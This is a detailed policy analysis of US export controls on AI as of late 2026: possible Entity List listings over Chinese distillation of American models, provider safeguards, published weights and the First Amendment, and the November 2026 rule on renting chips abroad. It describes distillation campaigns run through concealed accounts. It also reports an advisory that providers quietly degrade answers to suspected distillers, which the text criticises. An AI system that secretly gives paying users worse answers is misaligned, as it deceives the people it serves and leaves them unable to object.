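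### The proposed listing of Chinese laboratories

Current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune. Commerce could still punish the companies that do it by putting them on the Entity List. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported in July 2026 that the department had considered listing several Chinese laboratories in 2025. Officials also discussed an order making American companies liable for security breaches in Chinese models they hosted, and Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers over technology supply chains. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans.

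According to Uren, Reuters reported in June 2026 that Commerce was about to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. After Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had still not listed any of the laboratories over distillation.

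Adding a laboratory to the Entity List would tighten the rules on the answers a model provider could send it. Ordinary software that BIS has not put on the control list can go to most customers without a licence. A typical Entity List entry requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR, so a provider could break the rules by sending a listed laboratory even a newly written program for sorting invoices. But a provider that already bans Chinese customers does not knowingly send them anything, and the laboratory already conceals its identity.

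A listing would hurt the laboratory more by deterring its other suppliers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that a listing signals to cloud companies, chip distributors and equipment makers that doing business with the laboratory is risky. The laboratory's subsidiaries could escape the listing, however, because BIS has suspended a rule, adopted in September 2025, that extends a listing to companies at least half owned by a listed one.

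A listing would do less to keep Chinese models out of the United States. The Entity List restricts what people send to a company, and someone who downloads its published weights sends it nothing. Axios nevertheless wrote that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Cautious American businesses might drop the models anyway, which seems to be part of the appeal for some officials. One of their contacts described to Axios a slower campaign of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure.

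A House bill would go further by directing the government to identify companies that use "improper query-and-copy techniques" and sanction them through Commerce's blacklist, The Next Web reported. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act already allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets, and IAPS wants the government to consider using it against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It is unclear whether a model's answers are trade secrets, since the provider sells them to the public. American trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but allows reverse engineering, and distillation through a false account has elements of both.

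### Checking customers and helping providers

Commerce could instead require model providers to identify their customers, as it proposed for cloud companies in 2024. It would probably need to use emergency powers again, which do not depend on an export. Such a rule would bring careless providers up to the standard of careful ones, but would change less at a company like Anthropic, which already restricts Chinese access. Uren describes a large grey market that sells American models to Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists as well as to laboratories, and he expects government efforts to disrupt it to have little effect. He notes that the June controls on Fable 5 probably would have stopped distillation, but only because they stopped everyone from using the model.

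The government has so far preferred to help providers detect distillation. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share information with developers, help them develop good defences and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. In a second piece with the same main title, IAPS complained that the memo gave no detail on enforcement and overlooked the American chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

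Sharing information addresses a real weakness, because a laboratory can collect answers from several providers, each of which sees only part of the campaign. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared detecting these campaigns to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", but thought that developers could help by coordinating and that the government could assist them. Commerce already has a center that tests models, so it would be a natural place to run an information exchange, and it could do so without creating any new crime or licence.

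The September advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. But a provider that wrongly suspects a university or a small software firm would give a paying customer worse answers without telling it, so the customer would have no way to object.

### The "distillation crackdown" of autumn 2026

Some press reports that autumn, including *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), mentioned a crackdown on distillation alongside new export controls. The crackdown consisted of safeguards introduced by OpenAI and Anthropic, which are free to decide how customers use their services (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). No government agency carried it out. The Commerce rule that took effect on November 19 concerned rented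 chips, and the September advisory came from security agencies and imposed no duties.

Anthropic introduced some of its new defences in October. One prevents users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning in a useful form, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

The companies' measures seem to have had some effect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for its delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. This is one anonymous account, and large training projects are often late for other reasons. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month and said it performed as well as models three or four times its size. Still, the account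 is the best public evidence that private defences have slowed a Chinese laboratory, and no export licence was involved.

### Why published weights are outside the EAR

Even with complete information, a regulator would have little to enforce against open publication, because the EAR's exclusion for published material covers weights that a developer posts for anyone to download. The exclusion applies however capable the model is, and the developer does not have to know who downloads the weights.

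The exclusion depends on whether people may pass the weights on. Many open-weight licences restrict use, for example by forbidding work on weapons, and Meta's licence for Llama requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Weights released on such terms probably still count as published, because the public can obtain and share them. A developer that gives weights only to approved researchers has a weaker claim to the exclusion. Weights remain subject to the EAR until the developer posts them, so sending a private copy to a partner in Dubai the day before is an export, even if it would not need an export licence.

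BIS wrote the exclusion and could narrow it, as it has for some encryption software. Its encryption rules also suggest a milder option than licensing. People can publish most encryption source code freely, but they have to notify the government if the code uses non-standard methods. A similar rule for very capable models would give officials time to examine them before release but no power to stop publication.

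### From American to Chinese open models

In 2024, the main worry was that American developers were giving useful models to China. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had asked for advice on the question, and NTIA, Commerce's telecommunications agency, collected more than 300 public comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, because NTIA had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

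NTIA wanted the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the extra harm they make possible compared with closed models and existing tools such as search engines. It recommended a lasting programme to collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to some models. That was reasonable advice when open models offered attackers fairly little, but it relied on officials noticing any rise in risk in time, because nobody can recall weights after publication.

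By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, and the debate had shifted to their use in the United States. Axios reported that American companies were increasingly choosing them because they cost less and, in Kimi's case, performed about as well as American models. Officials began to worry about hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and about American dependence on them. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The Chinese Commerce Ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access.

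Export controls are the wrong way to address this new concern, because the models are coming into the United States. Commerce would have to use its separate powers over foreign technology in American supply chains, as it considered doing in 2025.

### The chokepoints that remain

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

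Limits on chips seem most likely to affect openly published models, both before and after publication. A laboratory needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, so the limits can delay the model or make it weaker. People who download the model later need chips to run it. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the size planned for GLM-5.5, takes up 6 trillion bytes at two bytes per parameter. That would fill the memory of 75 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 billion bytes each. Compressing the model to a quarter of that size would reduce the number of chips to about 19.

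That is beyond most hobbyists but well within reach of an intelligence service or a wealthy criminal group. Limits on chips can therefore restrict how many people use a large open model and how heavily they use it, but are much less effective at keeping it from one determined attacker. They also do little about small models, which run on ordinary computers.

The government could also intervene before publication, while only the developer has the weights. It could examine the model and ask the developer to hold it back, as officials did with OpenAI's hosted models in June 2026. This works only with developers that Washington can influence, so an American developer might comply, but Moonshot has no reason to.

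### Licensing publication and the First Amendment

If BIS required American developers to get a licence before posting weights, they would probably challenge the rule under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A requirement to get official permission before publishing is a "prior restraint", and American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech.

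Courts considered a close parallel in the 1990s, when the EAR required licences to post encryption source code online. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before that panel ruled. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

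It is harder for a developer to argue that weights are speech than that source code is. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works and to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a trillion parameters. The government would argue that it wants to control what the file does, regardless of what it expresses. But researchers do study published weights to understand how models work, and a developer's choices about how a model should answer are at least somewhat like an editor's.

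In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either allow the film or go to court, where it has to prove its case. The court must then rule promptly.

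BIS's ordinary procedure would fail this test. Officials have 90 days to decide and can pause that period, a presumption of denial puts the burden on the applicant, and ECRA removes most judicial review. Congress could write a better procedure for weights, but BIS could not expect the courts to approve if it just added weights to its existing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

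The government would have to explain what a restriction on American publishers achieves, and strong Chinese models make that harder. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model from China, stopping an American developer from publishing one prevents little harm.

### Do foreign open models make American controls pointless?

Controls on American models are useless for restricting many abilities now that China publishes models nearly as good. One example is the bug-finding in Amazon's report on Fable 5, which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could match.

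The claim fails for tasks that the best closed models can do and the open ones cannot. Two models may get similar scores on general tests while only one can break into a well-defended network, so officials would have to compare the models on the dangerous task itself. BIS's 2025 rule instead compared the amount of computing used to train them.

If Chinese open models are good partly because their developers trained them on American models' answers, better protection against distillation would widen the gap between Chinese and American models and make other controls more useful. But that protection depends on providers' control over their own services, since a licence requirement for weights would not have stopped any of the exchanges that Anthropic reported.

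Even effective measures would only delay Chinese developers. Ahmed wrote that the Chinese lag could be up to nine months. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, The Business Times reported. If each release still matched what the American leaders had a fixed time earlier, moving from a six-month to a yearly schedule would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six, adding three months to its average lag. The lag would grow more if having fewer chips also made each model weaker.

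The months before an open model catches up with a restricted one matter most to people who can use them to prepare. A company that maintains widely used software might spend three months finding flaws with the restricted model and another three getting customers to install the repairs. With a nine-month lead, it would finish before attackers had an equally good open model, but three months would be too short. Organisations that defend computer systems were given Mythos 5 first for this reason. The approach works only if they get access early and fix what they find.

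A delay of a few months helps less against biological weapons, since developing a vaccine or strengthening public health systems usually takes longer. An army that needs two years to buy and approve new software would also gain little from a nine-month lead. American developers can charge more for their models while they are ahead, and their lead may grow if they use their best models to build the next ones. Customers, including the American start-ups that rely on Chinese models, would face higher prices and fewer choices because of the delay.

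## Rented chips abroad: the November 2026 rule on remote access

A laboratory that has collected a rival's answers still needs chips to train a model on them. BIS has restricted sales of the best American-designed chips to China since 2022, and in November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring. But these rules covered only purchases, and Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips under the cloud exemption of 2009.

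### How renting became routine

Chinese companies began renting chips early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties, which was generally lawful. It also mentions an accusation that SenseTime bought banned components through intermediaries, which would be smuggling if true.

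The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. By August 2026, Washington was considering limits on remote access. In *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, Wang (2026) expected that such limits could give cloud providers and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia much more to check.

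### Megaspeed and Nvidia

In the days before BIS issued its rule, most public attention was on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that buys from Nvidia. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

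The allegations about the business itself are more serious. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. He adds that US policymakers are examining whether she is a Chinese government asset, but does not give the basis for the suspicion. A headline from The Information, which reported on the coming rule in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, puts Nvidia's chip sales to China through this relationship at more than $7 billion. That figure covers only the part of the deals that allegedly involved China, while the $12 billion is their total value.

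Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Officials were already weighing limits in August, though the scandal may have sped up the rule. A ban on renting also would not address the claim that chips physically went to China, because sending them there without a licence was already illegal. The rule's new licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore, fits that claim better.

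### The Remote Access Security Act

The House had already passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access, over the internet or through a cloud service, to any item subject to the EAR.

With that power, BIS could require a licence for the access itself, even if no chip was shipped or resold. Because "items" include software and technology as well as chips, BIS could also argue under the bill that a foreigner who sends questions to a controlled hosted model is remotely accessing a controlled item. BIS had no such provision to cite in the dispute over Fable 5.

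The sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519, are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The bill needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature (Mondaq, *House passes Remote Access Security Act*), and it does not appear to have received either by early December 2026. Wise (2026), under the same title, advised cloud companies to expect closer scrutiny of foreign customers, especially those with possible ties to China, and to document individual transactions.

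### How the rule reaches a rented chip

BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for the bill. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the EAR. It refers to the advanced chips that BIS already controlled as "super intelligence" chips, because a recent executive order requires agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

Under the new section, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer these chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies. The restriction depends on where the customer is based, and the data centre can be anywhere abroad, contrary to Johnson's description of the restriction as applying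 to data centres located in embargoed countries.

Servers containing the chips are also covered, as are related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. The usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply, so a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the controls by building a few American chips into a much larger machine.

BIS still controls the chip itself, and it made renting the chip out a forbidden use rather than declaring it an export. The rule applies even if the chip never moves, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. If an operator in Japan stops serving Japanese customers and gives the capacity to a Chinese customer, it has changed the chips' use and may need a US licence.

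The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has considerably narrowed but not abandoned its old position on cloud services. Small rentals and the use of ordinary software on an American server remain exempt.

### An operator in Osaka

Suppose a Japanese company lawfully installs 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Osaka for its local customers. Each chip scores 15,832 on total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. BIS set the threshold for significant computing at a combined 12,000,000 TPP.

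| What the operator does next | Computing for Chinese companies | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 700 chips to a company in Shanghai | 11.1 million TPP | No |
| Rents 1,000 chips to that company | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| Rents 1,000 chips to the company's subsidiary in Tokyo | 15.8 million TPP | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in Shanghai |
| Rents 1,000 chips to a Japanese broker, knowing that the Shanghai company will use them | 15.8 million TPP | Yes, because indirect access counts |
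| Rents the company 700 chips in Osaka and 700 at a linked site in Nagoya | 22.2 million TPP | Yes |
| Rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese online shop for its product recommendations | 15.8 million TPP | No, because of an exception |

It is less clear whether the operator has to count chips together if it rents 100 to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls these customers "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. A cautious operator would count all 1,000 chips together.

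### What a seller or operator has to know

The licence requirement depends on what the company moving the chips knows at the time. If a distributor sells to the Osaka operator in good faith, it does not become liable when the operator takes on a Chinese tenant a year later. The operator is responsible for that change, since it knows, or ought to know, who its tenants are.

That last point will cause the most trouble. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. Operators often cannot trace ownership from their own records. Ownership is also not quite the legal test, since the licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters. If a Chinese founder has genuinely moved a company's headquarters to Singapore, the founder may own all of it without making it a Chinese company under section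 744.24, though the operator would have good reason to ask more questions.

Brokers cause the same problem for this rule as resellers did for the 2024 proposal. In the table, the Osaka operator needed a licence because it knew about the Shanghai company. If it had not known and there had been no warning signs, it would not have broken the rule, so a Chinese developer has a strong incentive to use a convincing intermediary.

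The best reply to these objections is that the rule affects very few customers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting the 758 chips needed to cross the threshold costs about $13 million a year. Checking a few tenants of that size is much less work than the customer checks proposed in 2024, though it does not help much against a tenant that lies convincingly.

### What 12 million TPP can train

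A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives 15,832 per chip. The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to 757.96 H100s, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without a licence.

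Chips never run at full speed for long when they train a model together, because they wait for data from one another and sometimes break down. Assuming they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, a year of training at the threshold comes to:

758 × 9.895 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 3.156 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is about a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the January 2025 rule would have controlled a model's weights. A developer that stayed at this limit would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3's training, roughly doubles the speed and would cut the time to about five years.

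Newer chips reach the threshold sooner:

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | Approximate TPP | Most chips allowed without a licence | Operations in a year at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 15,832 | 757 | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| B200 | 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 36,000 | 333 | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| B300 | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 60,000 | 200 | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

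The H100 and B200 give the same result because the threshold limits total speed, not the number of chips. The B300's result is lower because a chip's TPP is its best score across all number lengths, and the B300 is exceptionally fast with 4-bit numbers, which are very useful for running a finished model but harder to train with. A Chinese developer that rents B300s for 16-bit training therefore gets about a third less out of its allowance than one that rents H100s or B200s.

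This is a tight limit for anyone trying to match the leading American models. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal concerned clusters more than a hundred times as fast. But the limit still allows a good deal of useful work. By the estimate given earlier, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 757 H100s could complete in roughly four months. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. On the same chips, a laboratory could train a model of V3's size on 16 billion tokens, roughly the size of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, in under four hours. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the training of large new models than to stopping a laboratory from using distilled answers to improve a model it already has.

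The threshold applies to running models as well as training them, and BIS says it is worried about both. A Chinese company that serves a popular chatbot to Indonesian users from rented chips nearby could cross the threshold without training anything.

### Linked data centres

BIS counts the chips in "linked" data centres together because an operator could otherwise put 700 chips in each of ten buildings and connect them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

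Developers already spread clusters across data centres for reasons unrelated to export controls. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on ways to spread them across regions. A rule limited to single buildings would have quickly become outdated.

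Large cloud companies routinely move work between sites and keep copies of data in several places. On a broad reading, such a company's whole foreign network might count as one linked data centre, and Chinese customers in five countries could together put it over the limit. A small operator with one building does not have this problem. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for comments to BIS.

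The limit also leaves a gap because it applies to a data centre or a linked group, and apparently not to the customer's total. A Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. To perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, it would need about 32,500 chips, or 43 such rentals. Training one model across 43 separate sites would be very slow, since the chips have to exchange results constantly. If the developer networked the sites itself, BIS could also argue that they had become linked. The sites would not need to be connected for separate experiments or for generating training data.

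### Data centres inside the United States

The rule almost certainly does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, because it applies only when someone exports or reexports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. A sale from Nvidia to an American data centre is none of these. BIS's wording is inconsistent on this point, since the summary refers to "overseas data centers" while a later passage says "wherever located".

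As a result, the Shanghai company could, oddly, rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence but not in Osaka. The difference makes some sense because American officials can subpoena an American provider or order it to close an account much more easily than a foreign one. But they have to know about the customer first, and Commerce appears never to have finalised its 2024 proposal to make American providers report foreign training runs. Congress could close the licensing gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the Institute for Security and Technology says is meant to clarify that some foreign access to computing hosted in the United States falls under export controls.

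Renting chips abroad may be less attractive to Chinese developers than it looks, because it would put their training data and unfinished models within reach of American courts, and the provider could cut them off at any time. Other rules still apply, including those on weapons work and military intelligence.

### Services that were already running

Data centres that were providing significant computing to Chinese companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. This grace period covers only these existing services, although Inquisitr wrote that the rule itself takes effect in 90 days. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

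An operator must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it. BIS's ordinary review can last 90 days or more, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline.

It is also unclear what happens to operators without a licence. BIS says they will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to withhold the next shipment of chips than a fine for breaking the law. For a foreign company with no American offices, that threat is probably stronger than a fine, because the company can ignore a fine more easily than it can do without Nvidia's chips.

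Morrison Foerster objects that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using. Operators can cite BIS's cloud letters of 2009 and 2014 against any suggestion that these arrangements always needed a licence. BIS could reply that the letters dealt with services and did not authorise the export of a chip to someone who planned to evade the restrictions on China. That reply might work against an operator that set up a data centre purely as a front, but it is much weaker against an ordinary cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese customer.

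### The exception for recommender systems

The rule requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exception matters commercially because some of China's largest internet companies need many chips to serve customers worldwide.

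It is also hard to police, because the same H100 can switch from ranking videos to training a language model. A social media company that rents 5,000 chips could use most of them for recommendations and 1,000 for something else without telling the operator. The operator could require the customer to make a promise in the contract, and might notice a change in how much data the chips exchange, but neither would prove what the customer was doing.

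### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The other main part of the rule now requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

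Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the seller files reports. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it planned to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

This looks a little like the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration abandoned because it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. The new list is far shorter and sets no limits on quantity, but a business in Singapore could make the same complaint. Even if its government cooperates with Washington and all its customers are Singaporean, it has to wait for a licence that a business in Japan does not need. BIS does not explain in the rule's summary why it chose these five countries. Brazil is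 harder to account for than the other four, which are in Southeast Asia, where operators have built many data centres that serve foreign customers. The reports about Megaspeed also give BIS an obvious reason to scrutinise Singapore.

A smuggler can respond by setting up in a sixth country. To discourage governments from ignoring smuggling, BIS has said it may restrict imports from countries that "tolerate evasion", require licences for more chips, or downgrade those countries' standing under American export rules. It could also add the people and companies involved to the Entity List. Governments that want American chips may respond to these threats by policing their own data centres, which would help BIS a great deal because it has few inspectors abroad.

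### Whose rule is it?

In a press release dated November 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, a strange thing for an agency to volunteer about its own regulation. The Information had earlier reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing the rule, and suggested that the rule might help the department answer its critics.

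The press release does not change the rule's legal force. ECRA gives the President power over exports, and the President can reasonably tell Commerce how to use it. Commerce issued the rule in its own name, and BIS must now apply and enforce it.

But it suggests that BIS did not make the main choices and may not be free to change them. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send comments to BIS. If BIS's technical staff agree that the threshold is too low or the definition of linked data centres too vague, they may have to persuade the Treasury and the White House before changing either. Operators could also have trouble finding out what a phrase means, since the officials who answer their questions may not have written it. Commerce had sent the June letter to Anthropic without an interagency review, but five months later other parts of the government were drafting BIS's most important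 AI rule of the year.

### Early signs from Chinese developers

By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and the deadline for existing services was still more than two months away. A Chinese developer renting a large cluster in Malaysia may not have lost access to any chips by then. The only evidence of the rule's effect was two forecasts in The Business Times of slower releases at Moonshot and Z.AI. Both are plausible, but they come from unnamed people who may have an interest in how damaging the rule appears.

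How much the rule hurts these companies will depend partly on what chips they can get at home. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of some chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. Pillsbury says the policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP with limited memory speed, including Nvidia's H200, and that the US government had announced it would take a 25 per cent fee on such sales. The Federal Register text caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so a Chinese developer that can no longer rent an H100 may be able to import a reasonable substitute, but it has none for a B200, which is far above the limit. The rule should therefore do the most harm to laboratories that were renting the newest chips.

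BIS will also review applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. An operator that already rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese company might get a licence to continue, perhaps on condition that it monitors what the company trains. If BIS grants many such licences, the rule will mainly give Washington a record of who is renting what, but if it refuses most of them, Chinese developers will have to look for computing power elsewhere by mid-February.

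## How the Bureau detects and punishes violations

BIS can enforce its rule on rented chips only if it detects violations. The bureau developed its methods for physical goods, which leave shipping records and end up in buildings that officials can visit. In 2025 and 2026, those methods led to large penalties over chipmaking machines and design software, and to criminal charges over smuggled chips. They do not appear to have led to any penalty over an AI model.

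### How a case develops

Exporters of goods usually have to file an electronic declaration naming the item, its value and the recipient. BIS analysts can search these records for odd patterns, such as a new company in Malaysia that suddenly buys thousands of servers. Other leads come from competitors, former employees and companies that report their own mistakes. Some leads come by chance. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a congressional hearing, a speaker said the government detected at least one case after a technology blog alerted BIS.

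The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, shows how a case can proceed. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

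McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt (2026) reported in *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* that the Justice Department had demanded documents from Nvidia, though their source said Nvidia was not the target. Prosecutors often subpoena records from companies that dealt with a suspect. No charges against Megaspeed appear to have become public by early December 2026.

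Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees Commerce, gave a more critical account of the same case. In a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she cited reports that Commerce had suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel got in touch. She also said the department had resisted months of warnings about Megaspeed from the Treasury, State and Defense departments. Commerce and Justice issued a statement the same day to correct what they called inaccurate reports, but it did not mention a suspension.

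The visit to Megaspeed was an "end-use check", in which officials go to a foreign site to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is what it claimed to be. BIS carried out more than 1,400 such checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a proposed amendment on the House Rules Committee website. BIS agents have no police powers abroad, so they need the consent of the host government and usually of the company. A company that refuses may lose its supply of American goods, a serious threat if it depends on Nvidia. According to the same amendment, an inconclusive check can put a company on a watch list by mistake.

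### What the government has to prove

BIS can close a case with a warning letter, bring civil charges, or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. The same conduct can lead to both civil and criminal penalties. Companies usually settle civil charges, but they can contest them before an administrative law judge.

If an item needs a licence for its destination or customer, sending it without one is generally a civil violation, even if the exporter made an honest mistake. For end-use controls, according to Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025), BIS must also show that the exporter had knowledge, but it is enough that the exporter was aware that a forbidden use was highly likely in the future. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal.

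The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, asked Congress to raise this maximum, noting that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million. Raising the fixed amount to that level would make no difference to a large chip sale, because twice the value exceeds $1.2 million for any transaction above $600,000. Under ECRA, the criminal maximum is $1 million per violation, and individuals can also go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also ban offenders from taking part in American exports.

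### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, admitted to 61 violations. One of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS relied on more than Cadence's actual knowledge, saying the company had "reason to know" who the customer was because it was aware of circumstances that should have made it ask more questions. Cadence's lawyers eventually noticed the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to a related organisation. Cadence pleaded guilty and paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures, including a BIS penalty that Peters put at $95 million.

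Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026. After BIS put one of its customers on the Entity List, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing the business. Its compliance staff then treated the finished machines as Korean, using a test from import law that does not appear in the EAR. The penalty was the legal maximum of twice the transaction value, so the machines were worth about $126 million. BIS accepted that the staff had applied the wrong test but did not reduce the penalty.

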